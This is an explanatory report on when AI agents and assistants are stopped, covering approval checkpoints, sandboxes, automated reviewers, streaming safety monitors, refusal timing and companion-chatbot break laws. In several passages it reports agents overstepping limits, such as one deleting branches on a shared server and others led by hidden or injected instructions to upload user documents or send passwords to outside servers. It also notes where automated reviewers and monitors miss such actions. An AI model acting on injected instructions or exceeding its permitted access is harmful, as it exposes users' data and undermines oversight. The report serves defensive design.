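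An agent should stop for approval before any irreversible action with serious consequences, however reliable it is. Suppose a wrong contract would cost $50,000 and checking it takes $2 of the user's time. If the user always noticed a mistake, the check would be worthwhile unless the agent was right more than 99.996% of the time. A company would need tens of thousands of comparable runs to establish such a rate, and the rate might not hold if someone hid malicious instructions in a document the agent reads (prompt injection). Always requiring approval for certain kinds of action avoids relying on an estimate that nobody can make precisely enough.

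For future work, Zhou and colleagues similarly propose mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. Companies already use such checkpoints. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, for a 2025 web-browsing agent, lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among its safeguards.

An agent should stop for approval immediately before it acts, when the user can see exactly what will happen. If it asks at the start of a task for permission to email a contract to a supplier, the user can't yet see the contract, the address or the attachments.

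Stops before irreversible actions need not be frequent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a language model classified about a million actions that agents took through the company's programming interface, and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, an agent would stop about once in 125 actions. But this is an average, and an agent that answers customers' emails would take irreversible actions much more often. The software should also not depend on the agent to recognise irreversible actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that a user asked to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

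Designers can sometimes avoid an immediate stop by holding the action back, as with a suspicious payment, or by making it reversible. For example, a file system can move deleted files to a folder where the user can restore them. The user can then review the deletion at a breakpoint, provided it comes before the system erases the files for good.

### What happens when people approve every step

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it ran most commands or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's account of auto mode, a setting in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the figure as 97%.

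As with the alerts that clinicians override, these rates don't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. The same announcement describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and during each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

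Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the habituation researchers have found with other repeated warnings. But even 17% is very low, so making requests rarer would not be enough by itself. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people are at work.

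Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers refused only six that it allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product, and one artificial command per session is a narrow test. Still, the result is a serious problem for any policy that relies on people to approve each step.

People also turn off approval requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission requests. If a designer makes an agent ask about every step, users may therefore stop approving steps individually.

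These results mean that a stop before an irreversible action gives less protection, but there is still a case for one. In the $50,000 example, a user who noticed only 13.6% of mistakes should still make the $2 check unless the agent was right more than 99.97% of the time. The stop would probably work better if it looked different from routine requests and stated the consequence, such as "This will send the contract to the supplier". An automated reviewer could also check the action, since the user may well miss a mistake.

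### When users stop the agent themselves

Users can supervise an agent by approving its actions, or by letting it work and interrupting when they see something wrong. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that people rely more on the second method as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.

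Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. New users had less need to interrupt because the default settings already made the agent stop for them.

Few of the interruptions seem to have been about danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Another AI model classified the reasons from the transcripts, so these percentages are approximate. The interruption rate therefore mainly measures how often people steer an agent and doesn't show how many harmful actions they would catch.

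The developers in *SWE-chat* stopped their agents in 4.5% of turns. In one case, a user asked the agent to update a project's description file, but it started installing software. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Much more often, developers waited until the agent had finished, then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this after about 46% of turns.

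The most common policy in practice is to check at the end of each turn. The risk is usually limited because a typical turn in these sessions lasted only about 20 seconds, and a check at the end of it is much like a checkpoint in a longer task. The risk is greater in the rare long turns, since one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more and few users will watch an agent for that long.

The data has several limitations. The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, about 16% of the sessions came from a single project, and the collection misses sessions in which the user completely abandoned the agent's work. A language model identified the objections and may have misread some of them.

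Supervision by interruption works only if someone is watching and can recognise trouble. A user who is reading email can't stop an agent in time, and one who runs five agents can't follow them all. Anthropic nevertheless argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The experiment with the testers supports that argument, but it doesn't show that watching works better. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in which people watch an agent and have to stop a dangerous action.

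### Grouping requests

An agent can stop less often by grouping its approval requests. The contract agent might save emails to 12 suppliers as drafts and ask the user to review them all together. This interrupts the user once instead of 12 times, and the agent can make the request at a breakpoint.

The agent has to be able to prepare the actions without carrying them out. It also has to wait longer for an answer, and if the first email contains a mistake, the other 11 may repeat it.

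A large batch is also harder to check. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the average confirmation took 38% less time with checkpoints than with a single check at the end, because people had fewer steps to consider at once. A user given a list of 12 similar emails may read the first two and approve the rest. We don't know whether people are more likely to notice one dangerous item in a list than in a series of separate requests. Until someone tests this, agents should group only similar actions with limited consequences, and ask for separate approval of each large payment or deletion.

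### Limiting what an agent can reach

Software can also confine the agent to a sandbox, an area where it can do little damage, and ask for approval only when the agent needs something outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets the agent change files only in the folder where it is working and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are necessary because an agent with free access to the internet could send out any secret file it could read, and one with free access to files could change the settings that keep it in the sandbox. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%.

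OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a sandbox with an automated reviewer. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions that OpenAI published, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 requests.

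A sandbox protects users even when they aren't paying attention or can't judge a request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that office workers can't be expected to evaluate a line of code before clicking "allow". It also describes a security exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's passwords to an outside server. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, another request for approval probably wouldn't have helped, but blocking the outside server would have.

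The sandbox also limits useful work. A contract agent that can't open the user's email can't look up the agreed liability cap there, and each exception the user grants makes the sandbox less secure. The agent can still damage whatever is inside the sandbox. In another case Anthropic describes, the sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because the product needed them. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers.

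An automated reviewer also makes mistakes. In tests Anthropic reported in its account of building auto mode, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's instructions as consent. For example, it might take an instruction to tidy up a set of changes as permission to overwrite their history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

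### Approving a plan in advance

The user can also approve a plan before the agent starts. The check then comes at a coarse breakpoint, when the user has just described the task and hasn't yet turned to anything else. Approving a plan also involves users in the decisions they usually want to make. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

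People seem to examine plans much more closely than individual commands. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of permission requests. In the *SWE-chat* data, presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of agents' actions, but 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted ended at that step. Neither figure shows that people catch dangerous plans. Users may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or because reading it gave them a better idea, and an agent is easy to interrupt while it waits for an answer.

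An approved plan can't cover what the agent discovers later. For example, a plan to "use last year's price list" doesn't specify what to do if there are two. An approved plan also doesn't protect against mistakes in carrying it out, such as choosing July 9 instead of the planned July 4. And it may be too vague to count as permission, since a user who approves "finalise the contract with the supplier" has not clearly agreed to an email accepting the supplier's terms.

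The plan should therefore name the actions that have effects outside the agent's workspace, and the software should compare each of the agent's actions with the plan. If the plan for the contract is to draft eleven clauses and email the result to one address, the agent can draft all eleven without asking. It should stop for approval when the email is ready to send, and also if it needs to write to anyone else.

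## When should a refusal come?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write an email telling a customer that a supplier's bank details have changed. Suppliers do change banks, but fraudsters send the same kind of email to divert payments. The assistant could refuse before writing anything, stop halfway through the email, refuse a few messages later when the user's purpose is clearer, or end the conversation. The longer it waits, the more evidence it has, but the more help a fraudster gets and the more work an honest user loses.

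| When the refusal comes | Basis for the decision | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | The request | The answer |
| Partway through an answer | The request and the text so far | The rest of the answer, and sometimes the part already on the screen |
| After several turns | The whole conversation, and sometimes earlier ones | Help with finishing work that is well under way |
| By ending the session | Repeated abuse, or signs that an agent has gone wrong | The chance to continue that conversation |

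The evidence on refusals comes directly from AI systems, though much of it consists of benchmark tests and companies' descriptions of their own products.

### Checking the request

The earliest refusal comes either from the assistant's own model, which its developer trained to decline certain requests, or from a separate guard model that classifies each request first. A user whose harmless request is refused this early loses only the answer and the time spent asking.

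The drawback is that a request alone may show little about whether the answer would do harm. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* that safety datasets disagree more about which requests are unsafe than about which answers are. They suggest that some datasets allow borderline requests because the answer may be harmless, while others treat them as requests to block before an answer is given. The email about bank details is one such borderline request.

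Some checks take long enough for the user to notice. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra automated check can delay the answer to such a request, and that the product may then show no answer. A user who turns to other work during the delay may come back to find nothing. OpenAI says a notice about the check doesn't mean the user has broken any rules, which is worth telling users while they wait.

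A system can also check the answer once the model has finished writing it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with this. If the product shows the text as the model writes it, the user may read the harmful part before the system withdraws it. If the product holds the text back until the check is done, every user has to wait for the whole answer.

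### Stopping partway through an answer

Streaming monitors avoid this choice by checking the answer while the model is still writing. Li and colleagues built one that scores each token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer after flagging a set number as harmful. To train it, they collected about 29,000 answers and had a language model label each sentence as harmful or harmless. They then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful.

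On average, the monitor needed the first 18% of a harmful answer to detect it. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of the text and more than 80% within the first 30%. The largest version missed 2.8% of harmful answers and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. A model of the same size trained on complete answers stopped 37% of harmless answers when Li and colleagues applied it to unfinished text.

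Requiring more harmful tokens before a stop leads to fewer mistaken stops but more missed harmful answers. When Li and colleagues raised this threshold, the share of stops that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low threshold for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

The error rates look less reassuring in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer than in the dataset. Most hospital alerts are false alarms for the same reason: the events they detect are rare. About 44% of the answers in the dataset were harmful. If only one in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor with the same error rates would stop about 10 harmful answers and 228 harmless ones in every 10,000, so about 96% of its stops would be mistakes.

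Stopping early isn't always a sign of accuracy either. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers. Two existing monitors, Li and colleagues' and a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, tended to stop before that point, possibly because they reacted to alarming words rather than harmful content. The paper promotes a rival monitor and used answers whose unsafe part was easy to locate, so the comparison may not apply to subtler cases. The problem is still plausible, because a streaming monitor can't see the rest of the answer, which can lead it to block sensitive but harmless text (*FreoStream*, 2026). For example, an answer that starts by describing how invoice fraud works may go on to explain how to prevent it.

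Zhao and colleagues report better timing for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. In about 86% of 813 answers, its first flag fell within the first sentence that people considered unsafe or controversial. Its overall accuracy was about two points lower than when a version of the model read the whole answer. The two timing results may differ partly because they were measured differently. A stop at the start of an unsafe sentence counts as correct if people have marked whole sentences, but as early if they have marked the exact token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses an even looser measure, which counts a stop as on time at any point up to the end of the unsafe passage, even if it comes far too soon.

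A streaming monitor can add very little delay. In tests for *SentGuard* (2026), each check took 36 milliseconds, and a typical answer needed 16 checks. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds in total, but running each check while the model wrote the next piece of text added only 36. For an innocent user, having an answer wrongly blocked is therefore a much bigger problem than waiting for the monitor.

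How much users lose depends on what happens to the text already on the screen. In a forum post, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a user who writes fiction with the product complained that blocked answers used to stop at the violation but now disappeared completely. This is only one person's account, but the difference matters because users may be able to keep the visible text, and it helps them remember what they were doing. A product could remove the flagged passage and leave the earlier text in place.

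The system can also rewrite the flagged passage instead of refusing, so the user still gets an answer if the flag is a mistake. Zhao and colleagues combined their monitor with CARE, a method that deletes the latest stretch of text when the monitor flags it and has the model try again, up to five times. In a test with a small model and mostly harmful requests, one of the two AI judges rated 85.7% of answers safe, up from 47.5% without the method. The retries added an average wait of about 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words.

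### Waiting for more evidence of intent

Some requests become suspicious only in combination. A user might ask for an email telling a customer about a supplier's new bank details, then ask the assistant to make it look as if the supplier's finance director wrote it, and then ask it to discourage the customer from phoning to check. By the third request, fraud is much more likely than it seemed at the first.

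Waiting gives an assistant more evidence about whether a user means harm, but delays the refusal if they do. Suppose 1% of users mean harm, and at each turn they are five times as likely as innocent users to write something suspicious. The odds that a user means harm start at 1 to 99, and each suspicious turn multiplies them by five. After one, two and three suspicious turns, the odds are 5 to 99, 25 to 99 and 125 to 99, or probabilities of about 5%, 20% and 56%.

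To see how many people this affects, suppose there are 10,000 users, and that 80% of turns from harmful users look suspicious compared with 16% of turns from innocent ones. The table shows what happens if the assistant refuses when a user's first one, two or three turns are all suspicious:

| Suspicious turns before refusing | Chance that the user means harm | Innocent users refused, out of 9,900 | Harmful users refused, out of 100 | Suspicious requests answered first |
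|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,584 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 253 | 64 | 1 |
| 3 | 56% | 41 | 51 | 2 |

If the assistant waits until the third suspicious turn to refuse, it spares more than 1,500 innocent users a refusal. But it then refuses only 51 of the harmful users, after already answering two suspicious requests from each of them. The 41 innocent users it still refuses lose more work than they would have at the first turn.

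The best moment to refuse depends on how bad the harm would be. If helping a harmful user is H times as bad as refusing an innocent one, the assistant should refuse when H is greater than the odds that the user is innocent. Those odds are about 20 to 1 after one suspicious turn, 4 to 1 after two and 0.8 to 1 after three. An assistant should refuse at the first suspicious turn if the request could help someone build a biological weapon, because that harm is far more than 20 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. It should usually wait if the worst likely result is an offensive joke. If the work lost by the third turn makes a mistaken refusal twice as bad as it was at the first, the assistant should refuse at the third turn only if helping a harmful user is more than 1.6 times as bad as a mistaken refusal at the first.

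The calculation probably overstates how quickly suspicion should grow, because it treats each turn as independent evidence. A crime novelist who asks one question about fraud is likely to ask several more. If the second and third suspicious turns were each only twice as likely to come from someone who meant harm, the probability after three turns would be 17%, not 56%. Nobody knows the true figures for ordinary chats, so a developer would have to estimate them from conversations that people have reviewed.

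### Judging the whole conversation

OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to look for such patterns. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message can seem harmless by itself but worrying as part of a long conversation, or of several conversations. To connect separate conversations, the company uses "safety summaries". OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these as short notes about earlier warning signs, kept for a limited time and used only for serious safety concerns.

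In OpenAI's tests of conversations about harming others, safe responses improved by 16% when the risk emerged within one long conversation. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, they improved by 52% when the risk emerged across several conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so we can't tell how often the model still failed. It also reports that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many innocent people the new system refuses in sensitive conversations, where mistakes are most likely.

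A late refusal can waste work that the user began expecting the assistant to help finish, much as a late answer to a clarifying question can waste an agent's work. The assistant can reduce this loss by refusing only the latest request and leaving the earlier work available. Applications built on a model may need to preserve that work themselves. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, after a refusal during streaming, an application has to change or remove the turn that triggered it, or clear the conversation history, because the model will otherwise keep refusing. An application that clears the history should first save the user's work.

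### Pausing or ending a session

A system may also stop a session because the agent, rather than the user, seems to be doing something wrong. OpenAI monitors its Astra models for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the system may then pause the conversation. The user can read an explanation, compare it with what they wanted, and let the agent continue if its actions were safe and the product allows it.

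In other cases, the same system ends the conversation permanently. This can happen on mobile devices or when OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data, and the user may get no detailed explanation. Developers using OpenAI's API can't resume a stopped conversation either. Whether an innocent user loses a few minutes or the whole session may therefore depend on which product they use rather than on how dangerous the action was. For API requests, the monitor also runs while the agent continues working, so the agent may already have acted by the time it is stopped. OpenAI advises people to review the agent's work.

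Anthropic lets some of its models end conversations with abusive users as a last resort. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says that the company introduced this mainly in case the models have welfare that abuse could harm, which it considers highly uncertain. A model may end a conversation only when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructs the models not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

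Ending a conversation restricts the user only slightly. They can't send another message in it, but they can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, which protects long conversations that contain useful work. An account suspension restricts the user more, because it takes away access to the service for a time. OpenAI lets people appeal suspensions, and trained staff review the accounts and conversations that its automated systems flag. A slow review makes sense for a decision that affects the user this much, and the model can refuse the dangerous request in the meantime.

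### How people react to refusals

An early study by Wester and colleagues (2024) compared several ways for a language model to deny a request. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), people found brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than those that gave more information or suggested an alternative.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate eight answers each while imagining either a harmless or a harmful reason for the request. Some answers complied fully. Others refused flatly, refused with an explanation, suggested a safer topic, or gave general information without details that someone could act on. People liked full answers best, even when imagining a harmful purpose. Among the alternatives, they preferred the partial answer, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model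 again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explaining a refusal also helped, but less.

Explanations may also stop helping if people see refusals often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people answers to 18 factual questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the answers were refusals. With two refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant.

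People were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Refusals also did not make them trust the system's other answers more. A company that trains its model on satisfaction ratings could therefore teach it to answer when it should refuse. But the refusals in this experiment were about missing or conflicting information, and people may react differently when a model declines for safety reasons. The explanations were also only a few words long.

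None of these experiments appears to have varied when the refusal came. The people in the study by Zheng and colleagues saw a single reply to each request, so they had no earlier work to lose. Nahar and colleagues put their questions in random order, so refusals came at different points in the session, but the questions were unrelated and people lost no more work to a late refusal than to an early one. People probably resent a refusal more after an hour of shared work, but this is an inference from research on other interruptions. Both experiments also relied on ratings and didn't let people rephrase a request or leave, so they measured how annoyed people said they were rather than what they would do next.

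### Partial answers

OpenAI replaces some flat refusals with what it calls safe completion, in which the model is trained to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and respond cautiously to the rest where it safely can. A partial answer takes less away from an innocent user than a full refusal, so the best time to step in can be earlier. In the illustrative calculation, if a partial answer prevented the same harm as a full refusal but was half as bad for innocent users, the assistant should give one at the first suspicious turn whenever H was above about 10, instead of 20.

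The partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested were deliberately vague and never said that anything was missing, so a user might act on one without realising that the model had left out something important. The experiment doesn't show whether people would like partial answers as much if the model told them what it had omitted, but an assistant should tell them anyway, so that an innocent user can look for the rest elsewhere.

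For the email about new bank details, the assistant could write the announcement and include a line asking the customer to confirm the details by phoning a number they already have. It should tell the user why it added the line. The warning does almost no harm to an honest supplier, but it prompts a fraudster's victim to check. The assistant doesn't have to decide at the first message which of the two it is helping, and it can still refuse if the user asks it to remove the warning.

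## When should a long conversation be interrupted for the user's sake?

A break reminder interrupts people because the conversation itself may be harming them. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot until 3 a.m. may be losing sleep, neglecting friends or becoming convinced of something untrue. Most safety interventions instead protect something outside the conversation, such as a contract or a bank account, and a well-designed one lets people get back to work quickly. A break reminder is partly meant to disrupt the user's absorption, so a slow return to the chat may mean it succeeded.

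The most comparable trials come from online gambling. The evidence from AI systems is mostly companies' tests of their own models, but US states have already passed laws requiring reminders and time limits.

### When absorption is the problem

Long conversations aren't always harmful. One user may spend four hours writing a novel with an assistant, in a state of flow, while another spends four hours confiding in a chatbot instead of sleeping. A reminder would disrupt the novelist's work like any other interruption and probably do little good.

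Breakpoints still matter for break reminders, but for a different reason. Ovsiankina found that people tend to return to unfinished tasks, so a reminder in the middle of a story may leave the user wanting to get back to it, while one at the end of a topic leaves less to return to. This is an inference from small laboratory tasks. A chatbot that ends every reply with a question can make such endings rare, so a company that wants people to take breaks could have its chatbot stop asking questions shortly before the reminder.

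### The clock or the conversation

A system can time interruptions by how long the user has been chatting or by what the user says. A timer is simple, doesn't require analysing private messages and can't be set off by a joke that sounds like a crisis. But it will interrupt a novelist who is in no danger and miss someone who is in danger ten minutes into a conversation.

A trigger based on the user's words can respond immediately. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) describes one example OpenAI plans for, in which ChatGPT would identify users who say they feel invincible after going without sleep. That conversation might last only five minutes, too short to set off a timer. But a word-based trigger can raise false alarms, and it misses users who never mention what is wrong.

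The model may also become worse at responding to danger as a conversation grows, which is when a timer would be most likely to interrupt. A timer in the surrounding software keeps working however long the conversation gets, so there is a case for using both the timer and the model's own judgment.

### OpenAI's reminder and what followed

OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT on August 4, 2025 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT*, 2025). During a long session, a message tells users that they have been chatting for a while and asks, "is this a good time for a break?" (Kumar, *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break during long chat sessions*, 2025). OpenAI did not commit to a fixed interval, but said it would keep adjusting the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful".

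A reminder could feel natural because it is easy to ignore. To find out whether it works, a company would have to measure how many people end the conversation, how soon they come back and how they feel over the following weeks.

Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions an intention to die, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

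Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because they give the model more chances to fail. If it responded safely to 99.9% of dangerous messages and failures were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer would be 2% over 20 such messages and 39% over 500.

Someone who rests for an hour and then continues in the same chat returns to a model that still has the long history to process, so a break alone doesn't solve this problem. The reminder could suggest starting a new conversation, or a separate safety model could check the answers.

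OpenAI has since put more work into recognising danger from what users say. In September 2025, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* later reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. This figure describes the model's replies, not what happened to the people who received them.

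OpenAI added safety summaries in 2026, so earlier warning signs can carry over when a user starts a new chat. OpenAI reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken summary could lead the model to treat an ordinary conversation as a crisis.

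### What the laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to LexBlog. Both require reminders at least every three hours, but they differ in whom they protect and what the reminders must say.

New York's rule covers users of all ages. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator (the company that provides the companion) to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. It must do so at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while the interaction continues, but the opening notice is required at most once a day. The governor's announcement, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, describes the rule as a way to "interrupt extended use", although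 the message doesn't have to suggest a break. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* lists the exemptions, which include systems used solely for a business's customer service or employee productivity, and those mainly for research or technical assistance.

California's three-hour rule covers only users whom the operator knows to be minors. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the message to remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. For adults, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and the law sets no interval for repeating the disclosure. An earlier version of the bill, described in California State Assembly's *SB 243*, would have required a notice to every user at the start and every three hours.

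SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general assistant that helps with spreadsheets but also acts as a confidant may therefore fall under the law.

By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, nine of which take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Washington requires reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, and Oregon requires a break reminder for minors at least every three hours, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

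| Law | Who it covers | Timing | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, in effect | All users | At the start, then at least every three hours | Notice that the companion is not human |
| California SB 243, in effect | Known minors | At least every three hours | Break reminder and notice that the chatbot is not human |
| Washington, from 2027 | All users | At the start, then at least every three hours, or every hour for minors | Notice that the chatbot is not human |
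| Oregon, from 2027 | Known or suspected minors | At least every three hours | Break reminder |
| California SB 1119, from July 2027 | Children under 18 | One hour per session and two hours per day by default | Limit on use |

SB 243 doesn't define a "continuing" interaction. If a dinner break restarts the clock, a teenager could chat for two hours and 50 minutes before dinner and the same again afterwards without getting a reminder.

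California is replacing this rule with SB 1119, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026. The law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

*SB 1119* (full text at GovBuddy, 2026) removes the three-hour reminder for minors. From July 1, 2027, operators must by default limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots, and only a parent can change these limits. Operators must also turn off push notifications by default, provide usage reminders and periodically tell the child that the chatbot is an AI, but the law sets no interval for these messages. They must also take reasonable measures to keep chatbots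 from discouraging children from taking breaks.

California may require neither the three-hour reminder nor the new limits in the first half of 2027. The section that removes the reminder sets no start date, and most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass.

The limits could also affect adults. An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, and can change a user's default limits only if it actually knows that the user is not a child. Such an operator might stop a 40-year-old after an hour.

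From January 1, 2027, a further New York law bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A companion may not use flattery or suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child. These rules apply from the first message. If they make the chatbot less absorbing, they may reduce the need to interrupt children later.

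### What gambling trials have found

Gambling companies can record what people do immediately after an interruption, so their trials are useful for judging break reminders. In 2014 Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths compared 400,000 online slot machine sessions from before a pop-up message was introduced with 400,000 from afterwards. The message appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. Nine times as many people stopped at 1,000 games when the message was in use, but they were still a very small share of those who had played that long.

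In a second comparison, published in 2015, Auer and Griffiths tested a fuller message, which added that few people play so many games and that playing longer doesn't improve the chance of winning. After the plain message, 0.67% of players stopped, compared with 1.39% after the fuller one. If a chatbot's reminder worked as well as the fuller message, about 14 in every 1,000 people who saw it would leave.

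These players had already played 1,000 games in a row, so they may have been unusually hard to stop. A 2021 meta-analysis by Bjørseth and colleagues found better results, with pop-ups having moderate effects on gambling behaviour. Many of the experiments took place in laboratories, though, where people may find it easier to stop than at home with their own money at stake.

Forcing people to stop can strengthen their urge to continue. In a 2016 experiment, Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues had students play blackjack on a computer with no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Students who had the eight-minute break reported stronger cravings to continue than those who had none. A chatbot that locks someone out in the middle of an emotional conversation might have a similar effect.

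A gambler who ends a session also may not spend less time or money overall, since they may open another casino's website or come back ten minutes later. The two slot machine comparisons therefore give better evidence about session length than about total spending or return to play. For the same reason, a trial of chatbot reminders should track people's total use for several weeks, including their use of other chatbots if possible.

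Reminders could be less effective in chatbots than in gambling because most chatbot users don't have as obvious a reason to stop as a gambler who is losing money. They could also be more effective because a chatbot can help someone plan what to do next, such as going to bed or calling a friend, whereas a slot machine can only display a message.

Studies of heavy chatbot use give reason for concern but don't show that reminders help. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes a supporter of regulation who cites research by MIT and OpenAI linking heavy ChatGPT use with greater loneliness, more emotional dependence and less socialising. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the correlation doesn't show that cutting back would make them less lonely.

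### Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores defends these reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He argues that people know they are talking to an AI but start to react as if it were human, and that a reminder interrupts them as they become attached. The supporter quoted in the California analysis adds that an immersive conversation makes it harder to judge a chatbot's information objectively.

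A reminder that a chatbot isn't human gives no new information to people who already know this, and they may soon learn to dismiss it. It might also hurt someone who is lonely. If it appears just after a user has told the chatbot about a divorce they have kept secret from everyone else, they may feel rejected or ashamed and stop talking, even though they have no one else to talk to. A reminder on a timer can easily cause this because it appears regardless of what the user has just said.

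The reply is that a lonely person needs the truth at least as much as anyone else. If the chatbot replaces human company, a comforting conversation tonight may leave the user more isolated next month. Some users may also come to believe that the chatbot is conscious or loves them, so the notice is not redundant for them.

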